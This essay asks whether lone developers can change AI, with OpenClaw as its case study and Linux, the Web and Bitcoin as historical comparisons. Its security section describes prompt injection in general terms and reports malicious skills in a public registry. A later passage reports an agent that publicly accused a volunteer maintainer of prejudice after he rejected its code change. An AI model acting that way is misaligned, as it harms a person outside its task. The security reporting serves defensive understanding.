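# Lone developers and AI: can one person build a tool that changes the field, and does wider access make individuals matter?

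## What does it mean to say that one developer can change AI?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a lone developer is someone who conceives a tool and first releases it with no co-authors and no employer directing the work. No such person can match the companies that train the most capable models, because those companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. But most people use a model through other software, which is far cheaper to write, and individuals start some of that software. A well-known recent example is OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program in which a language model carries out tasks instead of only answering questions). Peter Steinberger started it after a retirement that had left him bored (Fortune, 2026).

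People who say that one developer can change AI may mean at least three things. The tool claim, which is the modest one, is that one person can start a tool that many other people go on to use. A single good example proves it, because the claim is only about who started the tool. The field claim is that one person can change what everybody else in AI builds, including which products companies fund or drop and which ways of connecting software become standard. A million users don't prove this claim, since the tool they use may closely resemble earlier ones. The capability claim is that one person can now create, or cause harm with, a capability that once needed an organisation.

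The capability claim is the most ambitious of the three, but it doesn't imply the other two, and they are easy to confuse. Someone who rents a model and uses it to break into a hospital's computers hasn't created a tool and may not have changed what developers build. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worries about such people in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which lists misuse by small actors, chiefly through wider access to biological and cyber weapons, among five risks to civilisation. OpenClaw's success isn't evidence that he is right about weapons, and OpenClaw would still have its users if he turned out to be wrong.

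### The layers of an AI product

An AI product is built on a trained model, a very large file of numbers (called parameters or weights) that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the inputs needed to make a model: data, algorithms, computing power, and people with the skill to combine them.

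At the frontier this layer is extremely expensive. Reporters could first put figures on the expense after October 26, 2026, when Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a sale of shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), $2.38 billion went on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion, by the site's own estimate, on training, research and internal use. The second figure combines training runs with experiments and the staff's own use of Claude, so it shows the scale of spending rather than the price of one model. Sastry and colleagues note that specialised systems have done impressive things with much less computing, so the bottom layer is not wholly closed to individuals.

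A model's parameters can't produce a reply without inference software, which loads them onto chips, feeds in the user's text and generates the reply piece by piece. Writing this software takes skill and time but doesn't require training a model, so one good programmer can do a useful share of it. But running it for millions of people requires chips and electricity that cost far more than the code.

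An agent harness is the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Suppose a user wants a bug fixed. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions, such as opening a file or running a command. The model can only output text, so it names an action in an agreed format. If the action is to open a file, the harness opens it, adds its contents to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's reply contains no further action or the harness reaches a limit on time or money. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

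Writers disagree about where the harness ends. For *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) it is all the code and configuration apart from the model, which would take in nearly any application. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, is much stricter and sets four conditions that a system must meet while the task is running:

- a loop of reasoning, action and observation;
- an interface through which the model can perceive and alter something outside itself;
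- active management of what enters and leaves the model's context, the text it can take in at once;
- at least one control that doesn't depend on the model's obedience.

Without the loop, the system answers once and stops, and without the control, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reported. Macedo's conditions are better for working out what a developer has contributed, though the last one oddly implies that a weekend project with no checks is not a harness, however many people run it. The plainer definition above leaves that condition out.

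Macedo also points out that a harness doesn't change the model and needn't depend on any particular one. This matters a lot for the tool claim, because one person can write a harness without training a model, and can switch models when a better or cheaper one appears. The work mostly takes the developer's own time. Companies that train models write competing harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* calls these coding harnesses, meaning harnesses for software engineering.

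The application is the part that the user sees, such as a chat window or a button in an email program. It is often packaged with the harness. A first version may take one person a few weeks of evenings, and the larger expenses (hosting, support, security) tend to come once it has users. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said in *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (2026): "The models become the engine; the agent framework becomes the car." The comparison is fair about who gets noticed, because people choose cars and seldom ask who made the engine. It works less well for cost, because a carmaker buys each engine once, whereas somebody has to pay for a rented model every time the harness calls it.

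### Building on other people's billions

A developer who rents a model sends text to the owner's computers and pays by the token, a small unit of text. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the November 2026 price of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most advanced general model, as $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received. The cheaper Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10, according to *Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5* (Journal du Net, 2026). If a developer spends an evening testing a new harness that sends 5 million tokens and receives 200,000, the evening costs $48 on Fable 5.2 ($40 for tokens sent and $8 for tokens received) and $12 on Sonnet 5.5. Discounts for text that the model has recently processed would lower both figures.

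Her payments help cover the cost of training. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If that average held for her $48, about $7 would pay for running the model and the rest would go towards everything else, including research. But she pays her small share after the model exists, and she can stop tomorrow. Anthropic is committed for years. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), it has promised Google alone at least $114.5 billion through 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic carries the risk of building the model and spreads the cost over all its customers, so a single person with a credit card can be one of them.

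It helps that a trained model is non-rivalrous, an economists' term that Sastry and colleagues use, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for the next. But the chips that run it can serve only so many people at once. Anthropic told investors that its customers want more computing than it has, so a renter depends on the owner's spare capacity, its prices and its willingness to serve her.

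An open-weight model removes most of that dependence. Anyone can download and run its trained parameters, so the developer provides the hardware and nobody meters her use. She still relies on training that someone else paid for. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes such releases as a way for others to bypass the investment that a model requires.

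Both routes are forms of capability diffusion, the spread of an AI capability from the few who first had it to people with less money, computing power or skill. Pilz and colleagues focus mainly on another route, the falling cost of training a model to a given level of performance. As chips and algorithms improve, more people can afford to train models that only a large company could train before. But the same improvements also let the largest spenders go further. In Pilz and colleagues' model, big investors keep reaching new capabilities first, so an individual can do more every year without catching up. How reassuring or alarming this is depends on how quickly a capability spreads to individuals and whether it is dangerous at the level they can reach.

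### Who counts as a lone developer

The definition is based on authorship and direction at the first release. It settles most cases, though some of them awkwardly.

An employee's side project counts if she chose it herself and worked on it without instructions. Her contract may give her employer the copyright, but ownership has little to do with whether one person could create the tool unasked. A sole author inside a company doesn't count if the company assigned her the work, because her manager could have given it to a colleague if she had refused. Some employers let engineers spend part of the paid week on their own ideas, and these cases are harder to classify. It seems sensible to ask who decided that the work should go ahead, but people could reasonably classify some of them differently.

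A founder may gain helpers in the second week. If the tool was already public, she is a lone developer and remains one however large the team becomes. If the helpers wrote part of the first release, they are co-authors and she is not a lone developer. Letting a few days decide this is a bit absurd, but excluding every project with a team would be worse, because successful software nearly always gathers contributors and the definition would leave mostly failures. The label credits her with starting the project. Its growth may owe more to later maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the software and keep it working.

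A developer also counts as "lone" if they worked alone on only one layer of a system. Nearly everyone who builds a harness uses a model and code libraries made by other people. An AI coding assistant doesn't count as a co-author, even if it wrote most of the code, because otherwise soon no one would qualify as a lone developer.

### Four tests of being consequential

A developer is consequential if she changes what others build, use or suffer in a way that would not have happened as soon, or in the same form, without her. Four tests help check this: whether people actually use her work, whether it changes what others do, how much of that change would have happened without her, and whether anyone can undo the release.

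Real adoption means that people keep using the tool. Download counts and bookmarks on code-sharing sites are poor evidence of this because they reflect curiosity as well as use, and an automated system may download the same package many times a day. Better measures are how many people return after a month and how much other software would break if the tool vanished.

Change in what others do means change among people who don't use the tool. A rival copies the design, or a company cancels a product because a free one has appeared. The change can be for the worse, as when criminals take up a tool and their victims have to rebuild their systems. The claim that one person's tool can change the field needs evidence of this kind, which user numbers don't provide.

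Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person. It can be much smaller than adoption, as an invented example shows. Mara writes a small application that uses a rented frontier model and some clever instructions to turn recordings of meetings into minutes and a list of tasks. Suppose that 100,000 people take it up at once and use it every week for a year, which makes 5.2 million weeks of use. Mara passes the adoption test. But the model had become good enough for the job only a month before, and two companies that rent the same model had almost finished the same product. Without Mara, the first of them would have launched five weeks after she did, and the same people would have used its version for the other 47 weeks, or 4.7 million weeks of use. The difference is half a million weeks, less than a tenth of the total use of her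 application. Sparing her users five weeks of taking their own notes is worth something, but by any reasonable standard she fails the counterfactual test.

If both companies see Mara's application and give up, she has changed what others do, but her users are no better off than they would have been with a rival's product five weeks later. She could still make a lasting difference through the design of her tool, even though something like it was coming anyway. For example, she might keep recordings on the user's own computer, whereas both companies had meant to store them centrally. If later products followed her example, she would have made a lasting difference.

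Nobody can observe the world without Mara, so the evidence is always indirect. One can look for rivals who were already at work, measure how long an independent second version took to appear, or ask whether some necessary ingredient had only just become available. The last question matters a lot in AI. When a company starts renting out a new model, developers in many countries can try it the same day, and several of them will probably think of the same idea for using it. Wider access therefore makes it more likely that some individual will start the next popular tool, but less likely that it had to be this particular individual.

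When it comes to harm, individuals matter even if they are replaceable. If a thousand people gain the means to attack a water supply, each additional person willing to try adds to the danger.

The remaining test is whether anyone can undo the release if it was a mistake, however large or small its effect. Pilz and colleagues contrast companies that offer a model through their own service, and can therefore keep moderating its use, with those that publish the parameters, which "causes irreversible proliferation". Tools differ in the same way. Mara can switch off her application tonight. If she had published the code, copies would remain on other people's machines, but as long as they called a rented model, its owner could still block their requests. If she had published code that ran on an open-weight model, neither she nor the people who trained that model could stop the copies from working.

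## How did one developer's side project become a leading AI agent?

OpenClaw is free software that lets people give their computer instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app. A language model works out what to do and does it on the user's own machine, for example by running a command or sending an email. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, built the first prototype in under an hour in November 2025, according to Neurohive's *OpenClaw the Lobster That Took Over the World*. A year later, a non-profit foundation with paid staff looked after OpenClaw, and Nvidia and Microsoft had built products on it.

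### What Steinberger started with

Steinberger had already built a successful software company. In 2010 he founded PSPDFKit, which sold software that other companies used to display and edit PDF files in their own products. According to xergioalex's *OpenClaw your assistant your machine your rules*, PSPDFKit ran for ten years without outside money, and Dropbox, SAP and Apple used its software. In October 2021 the investment firm Insight Partners invested €100 million in the company, and Steinberger sold most of his shares in the same deal. Vindobona's *From Vienna to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports instead that he sold the company for around €100 million, which seems to confuse the investment with a sale price. Either way, he could afford to spend months on a project that earned nothing.

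He also had AI to write the code. Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI* (2026) describes OpenClaw as "vibe coded", meaning he told a model what he wanted and it wrote the program. But he had spent 13 years on a company whose software other programmers relied on, so he presumably knew what to ask for and what to reject. OpenClaw is therefore good evidence of what a wealthy expert can start alone, but much weaker evidence of what a newcomer could.

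### From Warelay to OpenClaw

Steinberger published the code on November 24, 2025, under the name Warelay. By early January he was calling it Clawdbot, a pun on a lobster's claw and Claude, the Anthropic model it first used. The earliest version ran only on Macs, took instructions through WhatsApp and had no add-ons, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*. It attracted only modest attention for two months.

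Anthropic then complained about the name on trademark grounds. On January 27, 2026, Steinberger changed it to Moltbot, a name from a group brainstorm at five in the morning. He didn't much like it, and two or three days later (accounts differ) he settled on OpenClaw. The new name dropped the allusion to Claude, and by then the software worked with other companies' models too.

The surge came in the same week. GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers share code, lets users bookmark a project with a star, and Li and colleagues count 60,000 new stars in the four days after the last renaming. By March 3 OpenClaw had 250,829 stars, more than React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, which had collected 243,438 in ten years. Li and colleagues credit press coverage and social media for the first burst. But a marketplace for add-ons, support for more models and Moltbook, a discussion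 forum for AI agents, arrived in the same few days. Nobody can say how much of the attention each brought, or how much was luck.

A second wave came from China in March, where visits rose more than fifteenfold in a month even as the government restricted the software in state offices. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had already planned to offer OpenClaw in its main phone app, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI «απλώνεται» στην Κίνα μέσω της σύμπραξης με την OpenClaw*.

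### A job at OpenAI and a foundation

In mid-February Steinberger announced in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future* that he was joining OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He had already spent 13 years on one company and didn't want to build another. He thought OpenAI offered the fastest way to bring agents to everyone, and he wanted access to its newest models and research. He had just had a huge success using other companies' models, but he believed he couldn't reach his next goal, an agent that even his mother could use, alone. Help Net Security reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the work to "quickly become core to our product offerings".

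Steinberger also promised to hand OpenClaw to a foundation. In July OpenClaw's website announced the foundation, an American non-profit with ten named staff, six of them engineers. The University of Michigan is its largest donor and OpenAI is another major one. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, and he also leads a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs, so the project's independence depends partly on trust. The licence lets other developers copy the code and carry on without OpenAI. *OpenClaw founder to OpenAI...now what?*, from Kilo, a company that sells hosted copies of OpenClaw, argues that they would do so if OpenAI ever took control.

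Steinberger counts as a lone developer because he wrote the first release with no co-authors and no employer. But by February 15, less than three months later, the project had 600 contributors and 10,000 commits (saved changes to the code), according to Willison (2026). In a talk quoted by The AI Corner, Steinberger said that almost 3,000 people had code in it after eight months. He made every architectural decision and every release himself until January, so the basic design is his, but other people wrote much of the code that people run today.

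OpenClaw released version 2.0 on August 30. In a post on its website, the team credited 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), about half of all those the project had ever accepted. The team had put out 106 releases in 230 days, then went nearly seven weeks without one because the volume of work had outgrown its methods. The new version simplified installation, rebuilt the browser app and let several people share a session with the same agent.

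Meanwhile, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had concluded in *After the Party* that the boom was over. They found that commits peaked at 16,832 in May and fell to 7,124 in June, and that the creation of new add-ons had peaked in March. They may well be right about the add-ons, but the June figure looks more like a dip for the core software. The total was 68,858 commits in mid-July, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) put it at more than 80,000 by August 26. The project was still releasing updates in October, when OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) added full backups. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026), a summary of an interview with the foundation's chief architect, Vincent Koc, suggests that by its first birthday the project was seeking large companies as customers for its approach.

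### How it works

OpenClaw is an agent harness that runs all the time as a single program on the user's machine. Its central part, the gateway, is a small server that passes messages between the chat apps, the model and the tools.

The team's post about version 2.0 gives an everyday example. Your brother messages to ask which iPad you bought for your dad, and you tell the agent to find out and answer him. The chat app delivers your message to the gateway. OpenClaw sends it to the model together with the agent's stored memory and a list of the tools it may use. The model returns a request to search your email for the receipt, OpenClaw runs the search and sends back the result, and the model then returns a request to message your brother.

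Three features make this more than a chatbot with a search button:

- **Skills** are folders containing a text file that explains, mostly in ordinary language, how to do a particular task and which tools to use. Users can write their own, let the agent write one or download other people's from a public registry called ClawHub. All Things Open credits skills with turning early curiosity into daily use.
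- **Memory** also consists of plain text files. One describes the agent's personality and rules, another stores what it has learned, and OpenClaw loads both when it starts.
- **Scheduled wake-ups**, which the developers call a heartbeat, let the agent act without a new message. UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes it checking in at intervals while its owner sleeps. It can watch an inbox for emails from a school, for instance, and send a text when homework is due.

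The model itself is replaceable. Users can rent Claude, GPT or Gemini, or run an open-weight model at home.

Little of this was new on its own. O'Reilly compares the excitement with that of April 2023, when AutoGPT, an earlier open-source agent, became famous for running a model in a loop. Chat apps had hosted bots for years. Li and colleagues say the new part was combining a familiar chat window, full access to the computer and an open marketplace, and they credit OpenClaw with bringing agents to non-technical people for the first time. That is a little generous, since one of its maintainers warned in January that anyone who couldn't use a command line couldn't use it safely. OpenClaw could also use far better models than AutoGPT had, which other people had developed.

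### How many people use it?

The most quoted measure is the project's GitHub star count, which was about 388,000 in late August. Starring a project takes one click and doesn't commit the user to anything. The count had already passed 360,000 by late April, so the project gained most of its stars in three months and relatively few in the next four. The size of the peak is uncertain, since O'Reilly reports 25,000 stars in a single day and Li and colleagues report a peak rate of 17,084 a day.

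Download counts sound more impressive but are worse evidence of how many people use OpenClaw. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) equates downloads with people in its title, but the article reports 4.7 million downloads in one week. The foundation made a similar claim in July, citing "4.5 million new claws being born every week". If each of those were a new user, OpenClaw would have gained more users every week than the roughly 3 million monthly users Li and colleagues report for April. More likely, the same machines downloaded it repeatedly, because the project released a new version roughly every two days.

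The figure of 3 million monthly users is the closest thing to a measure of real use, but it is hard to verify because the software runs on private computers that outsiders can't easily count. Security firms scan the internet for copies that accept connections from anywhere, and one scan found 21,639 at the end of January. Li and colleagues report more than 500,000 by late March. These scans miss every copy that its owner has set up properly, so the true number of installations was probably higher.

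Nobody pays the project for OpenClaw. Users may pay a model company for tokens or a firm such as Kilo to host a copy, but no public source gives the total number of these customers.

The agent plausibly has millions of users and almost certainly has hundreds of thousands of installations. Nobody has published the share of users who return after a month. Use of its add-ons, called skills, is fairly concentrated. Xiong and Zhang counted 62 million downloads across 65,175 skills in June. Nearly half went to the most downloaded tenth of skills, and the median skill had only 515 downloads.

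### The security record

An agent that reads strangers' emails and can run commands is dangerous even when its code has no bugs. Li and colleagues, drawing on Microsoft's security researchers, list three conditions that create the danger: access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and the ability to act on outside services. OpenClaw met all three by design. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and the model can't reliably distinguish them from its owner's. If the agent follows them, it may hand over its owner's files.

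Exposed installations were the most visible problem. OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but many users put it on the open internet by mistake or for convenience. The January count came from the scanning company Censys (SecurityWeek, 2026). Of the half a million copies visible in late March, attackers could have taken over at least 15,000 through publicly known flaws.

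The skills registry was also unsafe. In early February the firm Koi Security found that 341 of 2,857 skills, or about 12%, were malicious. Some of them installed programs that stole passwords. Later investigations raised the total to 1,184, but the registry was many times larger by then, so the malicious share may have fallen. The project began scanning skills automatically, with help from services including the Google-owned VirusTotal.

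Xiong and Zhang checked how well the scanners work. Two people with software security experience reviewed 180 skills by hand, without seeing the scanners' verdicts, and marked those that deserved a closer look. The best of three scanners caught 61% of these and the worst caught 22%. About a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged also deserved a closer look, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe. The rates may not hold for the whole registry, because the sample came from a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, and a skill that deserves a closer look isn't necessarily malicious.

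Steinberger thinks critics have exaggerated OpenClaw's security problems. In a security post on the project's website, he counted 1,309 reports of flaws between January 10 and April 30, of which the project rejected 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 labelled critical. He also objected to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, because the researchers had switched off the protections first. His complaint about junk reports is believable, since other open-source projects were overwhelmed by them at the time. But by his own count, the project published 535 reports, or nearly five a day.

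### Which problems came from one person's choices?

Steinberger has admitted that he began with "trust instead of security", Vindobona reports. Several of the later problems came from decisions he made before anyone else reviewed the code.

The developer's most important design decision was to put the model and the tools in one program with all the powers of the user's own account. If hidden text fools the model, nothing in the design protects the user's files. This was a sensible way to build a toy for himself, and he still describes OpenClaw as software for one trusted person per agent. It became a serious problem when strangers installed the same design on work computers. He also made the program trust any connection from the same machine, which Li and colleagues identify as the root of several severe flaws. The program stored passwords and access keys as plain text.

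Responsibility for the ClawHub registry is less clear. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill, and Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* found no filtering or moderation of uploads. The registry opened in late January, just as outside contributors were arriving, and the project had no security team or process for reviewing skills. Responsibility therefore lies with the whole project, which had suddenly grown from one person to many, and not only with Steinberger.

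Other problems weren't his doing. Users exposed their own machines. OpenClaw can require approval before it runs a command, but Microsoft found that most users turned this off. No company has solved prompt injection, so a reviewer could have warned him about it but not fixed it.

Version 2.0 suggests that having a lone developer doesn't explain all of the project's security weaknesses. By August the project had paid engineers and help from Nvidia, Microsoft and Tencent. Yet the sandbox, which isolates untrusted code, was still off by default. Passwords and keys were stored unencrypted on disk, and the new shared sessions did not firmly separate users' files. Maintainers told GitHub that users complained whenever they tightened the restrictions. Another developer reviewing the code in November 2025 would probably have caught the readable passwords, but might well have left the sandbox off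 because people wanted an agent that could do things.

### What other developers and companies did in response

Other developers were the first to respond, releasing four offshoots (NanoClaw, ZeroClaw, PicoClaw and Nanobot) within two weeks of the surge. Li and colleagues later classified more than 50. The changes in effect corrected Steinberger's early decisions, mostly about security, how tasks run and where the software runs. NanoClaw, for example, keeps each agent in a sealed container.

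Large companies followed within months. Nvidia released NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw together with Nvidia's own open-weight models and a more secure environment to run them in. Linux Journal's *OpenClaw in 2026* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calling OpenClaw "probably the single most important release of software, probably ever". Huang has a commercial interest in praising it, since Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on. Microsoft's change of mind is better evidence of OpenClaw's importance. In February its chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw to a virus, but by May his staff were testing a desktop built on it. Microsoft then announced Scout, an always-on agent for businesses that uses OpenClaw's code. Tencent assigned full-time maintainers to the project, and Red Hat formed a team for it.

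One person also built Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents could post, most of them running on OpenClaw. Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, launched it on January 28. He said that an AI assistant had written all of the code. The site became famous within days for posts in which agents seemed to discuss philosophy and plot against humans, although people had prompted or faked many of the best-known ones.

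In February, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database, which included 35,000 email addresses and the access tokens of 1.5 million agents. The database also showed that only 17,000 people owned those agents, about 88 each. Meta bought Moltbook on March 10, six weeks after the launch. A few days of attention and a product that hardly worked as advertised were enough for Schlicht to change how one of the world's largest companies spent its money. His case makes it harder to treat a company's reaction as proof that a tool is good.

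### The four tests

OpenClaw passes the adoption test. The headline figures are inflated and nobody knows how many users stay, but it does well on section one's other measure, how much software would break if the tool vanished. NemoClaw, Scout, Kilo's hosted service and dozens of offshoots all depend on its code or descend from it.

OpenClaw also clearly changed what other people did. Nvidia and Microsoft used its code, which ties their work to Steinberger's much more directly than if they had launched something similar a few months later. Some of the changes were for the worse, and some affected people who had never installed OpenClaw. Willison describes an agent, apparently running on OpenClaw, that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting tool. When the volunteer Scott Shambaugh rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

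The counterfactual test is much harder. Any programmer with a credit card had access to everything Steinberger needed, and AutoGPT had made the basic idea famous more than two years earlier. After OpenClaw took off, people accused him of stealing it and sent him links to projects he had never seen. If a few of those projects were similar, others were already working on the same thing. The companies that owned the models could also have built a personal agent, and it seems very likely that one would have done so during 2026.

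But they would probably have built something different. Vindobona suggests that firms such as Google had held back because of the security risks, which Steinberger could ignore because he had no customers or legal department. A company would also have had little reason to make its agent work with rivals' models or to give away the code. So Steinberger probably brought personal agents forward by some months, and he may have had a more lasting effect on their form, since the most popular one is open, runs on the user's own machine and works with any model. The security problems also come with that form. This is a judgement, because nobody knows when the first independent equivalent would have appeared.

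Nobody can undo the release. The licence lets anyone keep, change and pass on the code, and by August GitHub users had made about 81,000 copies of it. If Steinberger deleted the original, the copies would keep working, though the owners of rented models could still block some of them. Moltbook, by contrast, runs as a single website. When a journalist reported a security hole in January, Schlicht took the site offline and fixed it.

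## Which earlier technologies began with one person, and would they have appeared anyway?

OpenClaw is only a year old, so it is hard to say when something like it would have appeared otherwise. We can make a better guess about Linux, the World Wide Web and Bitcoin, which are older. Each began with one person, though Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator may have been a group, and all three easily pass the adoption test.

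### Linux

Linux is a kernel, the part of an operating system that shares out a computer's processor, memory and devices among its programs. Linus Torvalds, a computer science student in Helsinki, started it in 1991 because he wanted something like the university's Unix system on his own PC. According to *The early days of Linux*, by his friend and fellow student Wirzenius (2023), Torvalds later said that a commercial Unix for a PC cost so much that it was easier to write one.

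The earliest version of Linux only ran two tasks at once, one printing the letter A and the other the letter B. By August 25, 1991, Torvalds had enough to announce it to users of Minix, a small Unix-like system for teaching. In *What would you like to see most in minix*, Torvalds (1991) called it "just a hobby, won't be big and professional like gnu". GNU was Richard Stallman's project to write a complete free Unix, and it had produced most of the parts except a working kernel. Torvalds's system could already run GNU's compiler, which turns source code into programs, and its shell, which runs typed commands. He put his code online in September, but admitted in notes reprinted by PCLinuxOS Magazine that this first release didn't run.

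Torvalds told the electronic magazine Meta (1993) that he wrote most of the code himself up to version 0.12, released in January 1992. By November 1993 his share had fallen to about half, and other people had written all of the networking code. He also had some help before Linux was released. In the spring of 1991, Wirzenius wrote him a function for printing text and numbers, because Torvalds hadn't yet learned how to write that kind of function. One function hardly makes Linux a joint work, though a strict reader could call Wirzenius a co-author for it.

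Torvalds thought Linux would never have got going without the internet. It brought him testers, who found faults and asked for features he hadn't cared about, such as using the disk as extra memory. Today Linux runs on billions of devices, including Android phones and most of the servers behind websites. In 1991 it had two serious rivals. GNU was working on a kernel called the Hurd, and a married couple, William and Lynn Jolitz, were developing 386BSD, which adapted the University of California's version of Unix to the same Intel chip Torvalds used. Torvalds told Meta that Linux would probably never have happened if 386BSD had been available when he started.

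### The World Wide Web

Tim Berners-Lee was a software engineer at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, when he proposed a system of linked documents in March 1989. CERN kept losing track of information as people came and went. Nobody had assigned him the work, but his manager called the proposal "vague but exciting" and let him buy a computer to try it on. By the end of 1990 he had written the first web server and the first browser, and had worked out the Web's three basic conventions: an address for every page (the URL), a way for computers to request pages (HTTP) and a format for writing them (HTML).

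Almost all the Web's ingredients were old. The internet had used its present protocols since 1983, and people had written about hypertext (text with links) since the 1960s. Berners-Lee combined them and dropped a requirement that many hypertext designers thought essential, that links should never break. On the Web, anyone can link to any page without asking its owner or registering the link anywhere. If the page disappears, the reader gets an error message. This was untidy, but it meant no central body had to keep up with the Web's growth.

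Berners-Lee is a borderline lone developer. His colleague Robert Cailliau helped him write a second proposal in 1990, and a student, Nicola Pellow, wrote a simple browser that worked on many kinds of computer. Berners-Lee had the whole system running before her browser existed, but he included it in the software he offered to the public in August 1991. The Web became popular in 1993 with Mosaic, a browser that showed pictures alongside text, written by Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina of the University of Illinois.

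The Web's main rival was Gopher, which a team at the University of Minnesota released in 1991. It presented the internet's contents as menus of files, and for a while it carried more traffic than the Web. Early in 1993 the university announced that it would charge some organisations for its server software, and on April 30 CERN gave up its rights to the Web's code. Many accounts say this is why the Web won. It surely helped, but the Mosaic browser was spreading in the same months, and nobody can separate the two effects. A popular system for browsing documents over the internet already existed when the public first heard of the Web, so there would have been one without Berners-Lee, though it might have used menus instead of links or charged fees.

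### Bitcoin

On October 31, 2008, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto sent a nine-page paper on Bitcoin to a cryptography mailing list. Nakamoto released the software the following January. Nobody has established who Nakamoto was, and the name may stand for several people rather than a lone developer.

Digital money is hard to make because anyone can copy a file, so an owner could spend the same coin twice. Earlier systems relied on a company to keep the accounts. Bitcoin instead gives every participant a copy. Their computers compete to add the next block of payments by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing, and the winner earns new coins. Each block refers to the one before it, so anyone trying to erase an old payment would have to redo all the later puzzles faster than everybody else combined.

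Nakamoto took the puzzle from Hashcash, Adam Back's 1997 scheme for discouraging junk email, and the chain of records from early 1990s work on timestamping digital documents. In 1998, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo had each sketched a currency based on such puzzles, called b-money and bit gold. Neither had become working software, and Szabo was still asking for help to program his in 2008. Nakamoto did write a working program, and Hal Finney, a programmer who had built a related system, ran it within days of its release and received the first payment on January 12, 2009. Others soon contributed code, and by the spring of 2011 Nakamoto had stopped taking part.

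Thousands of other cryptocurrencies followed Bitcoin. Ransomware also boomed, because criminals who locked up a hospital's files could now collect payment from abroad without a bank. When Bitcoin launched in 2009, no known rival was close to release. The necessary ideas had been available for about ten years and nobody had combined them successfully, which suggests that a working system might have taken years longer to appear without Bitcoin's author. The case that one person was necessary is therefore stronger for Bitcoin than for Linux or the Web.

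### The argument from multiple discovery

Sociologists have long doubted that particular inventors matter much. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by two or more people. Newton and Leibniz both devised calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. If people who have no contact with each other keep producing the same thing, the cause can't be one remarkable mind. Ogburn and Thomas thought it was the stock of existing knowledge and equipment, and asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010).

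In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiple, including those that only one person seems to have made. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, for instance, that Henry Cavendish left many results unknown at his death and other scientists rediscovered them. Merton thought that an exceptional scientist does alone what would otherwise take a large number of less gifted ones. If so, without that scientist, many people would each do part of the work.

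The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of its entries are close together, such as the four astronomers who saw sunspots in 1611, but others are decades apart. Kant published his theory of how the solar system formed in 1755, and Laplace published his in 1796. Mendel reported his laws of heredity in 1865, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Neither discovery needed one particular person, but gaps of 41 and 35 years are far too long to call the first person unimportant.

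The claim is also hard to test. Ogburn argued that a list of things invented only once would prove little, because nobody has a reason to reinvent something once it is famous. That is true, but it means the lack of a duplicate never counts against inevitability, even though duplicates count in favour of it.

Merton added two cautions in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963). He pointed out that a discovery is inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. We usually don't know how many people tried and failed to solve a problem, so we can't say how many have to work on it before a solution becomes likely. He also noted that a published discovery can be ignored and have no effect until somebody makes it again. Bitcoin's history looks rather like this. Dai and Szabo had published much of the idea, but it had almost no effect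 until Nakamoto released a program that people could run.

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, took the argument into patent law. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys of hundreds of important technologies and concludes that almost every one was invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. Lemley wrote that if patents are meant to encourage a lone genius to solve what nobody else could, as is usually argued, patent offices should refuse to protect the majority of the most important inventions. He thought patents might still be useful, though, because they encourage inventors to race.

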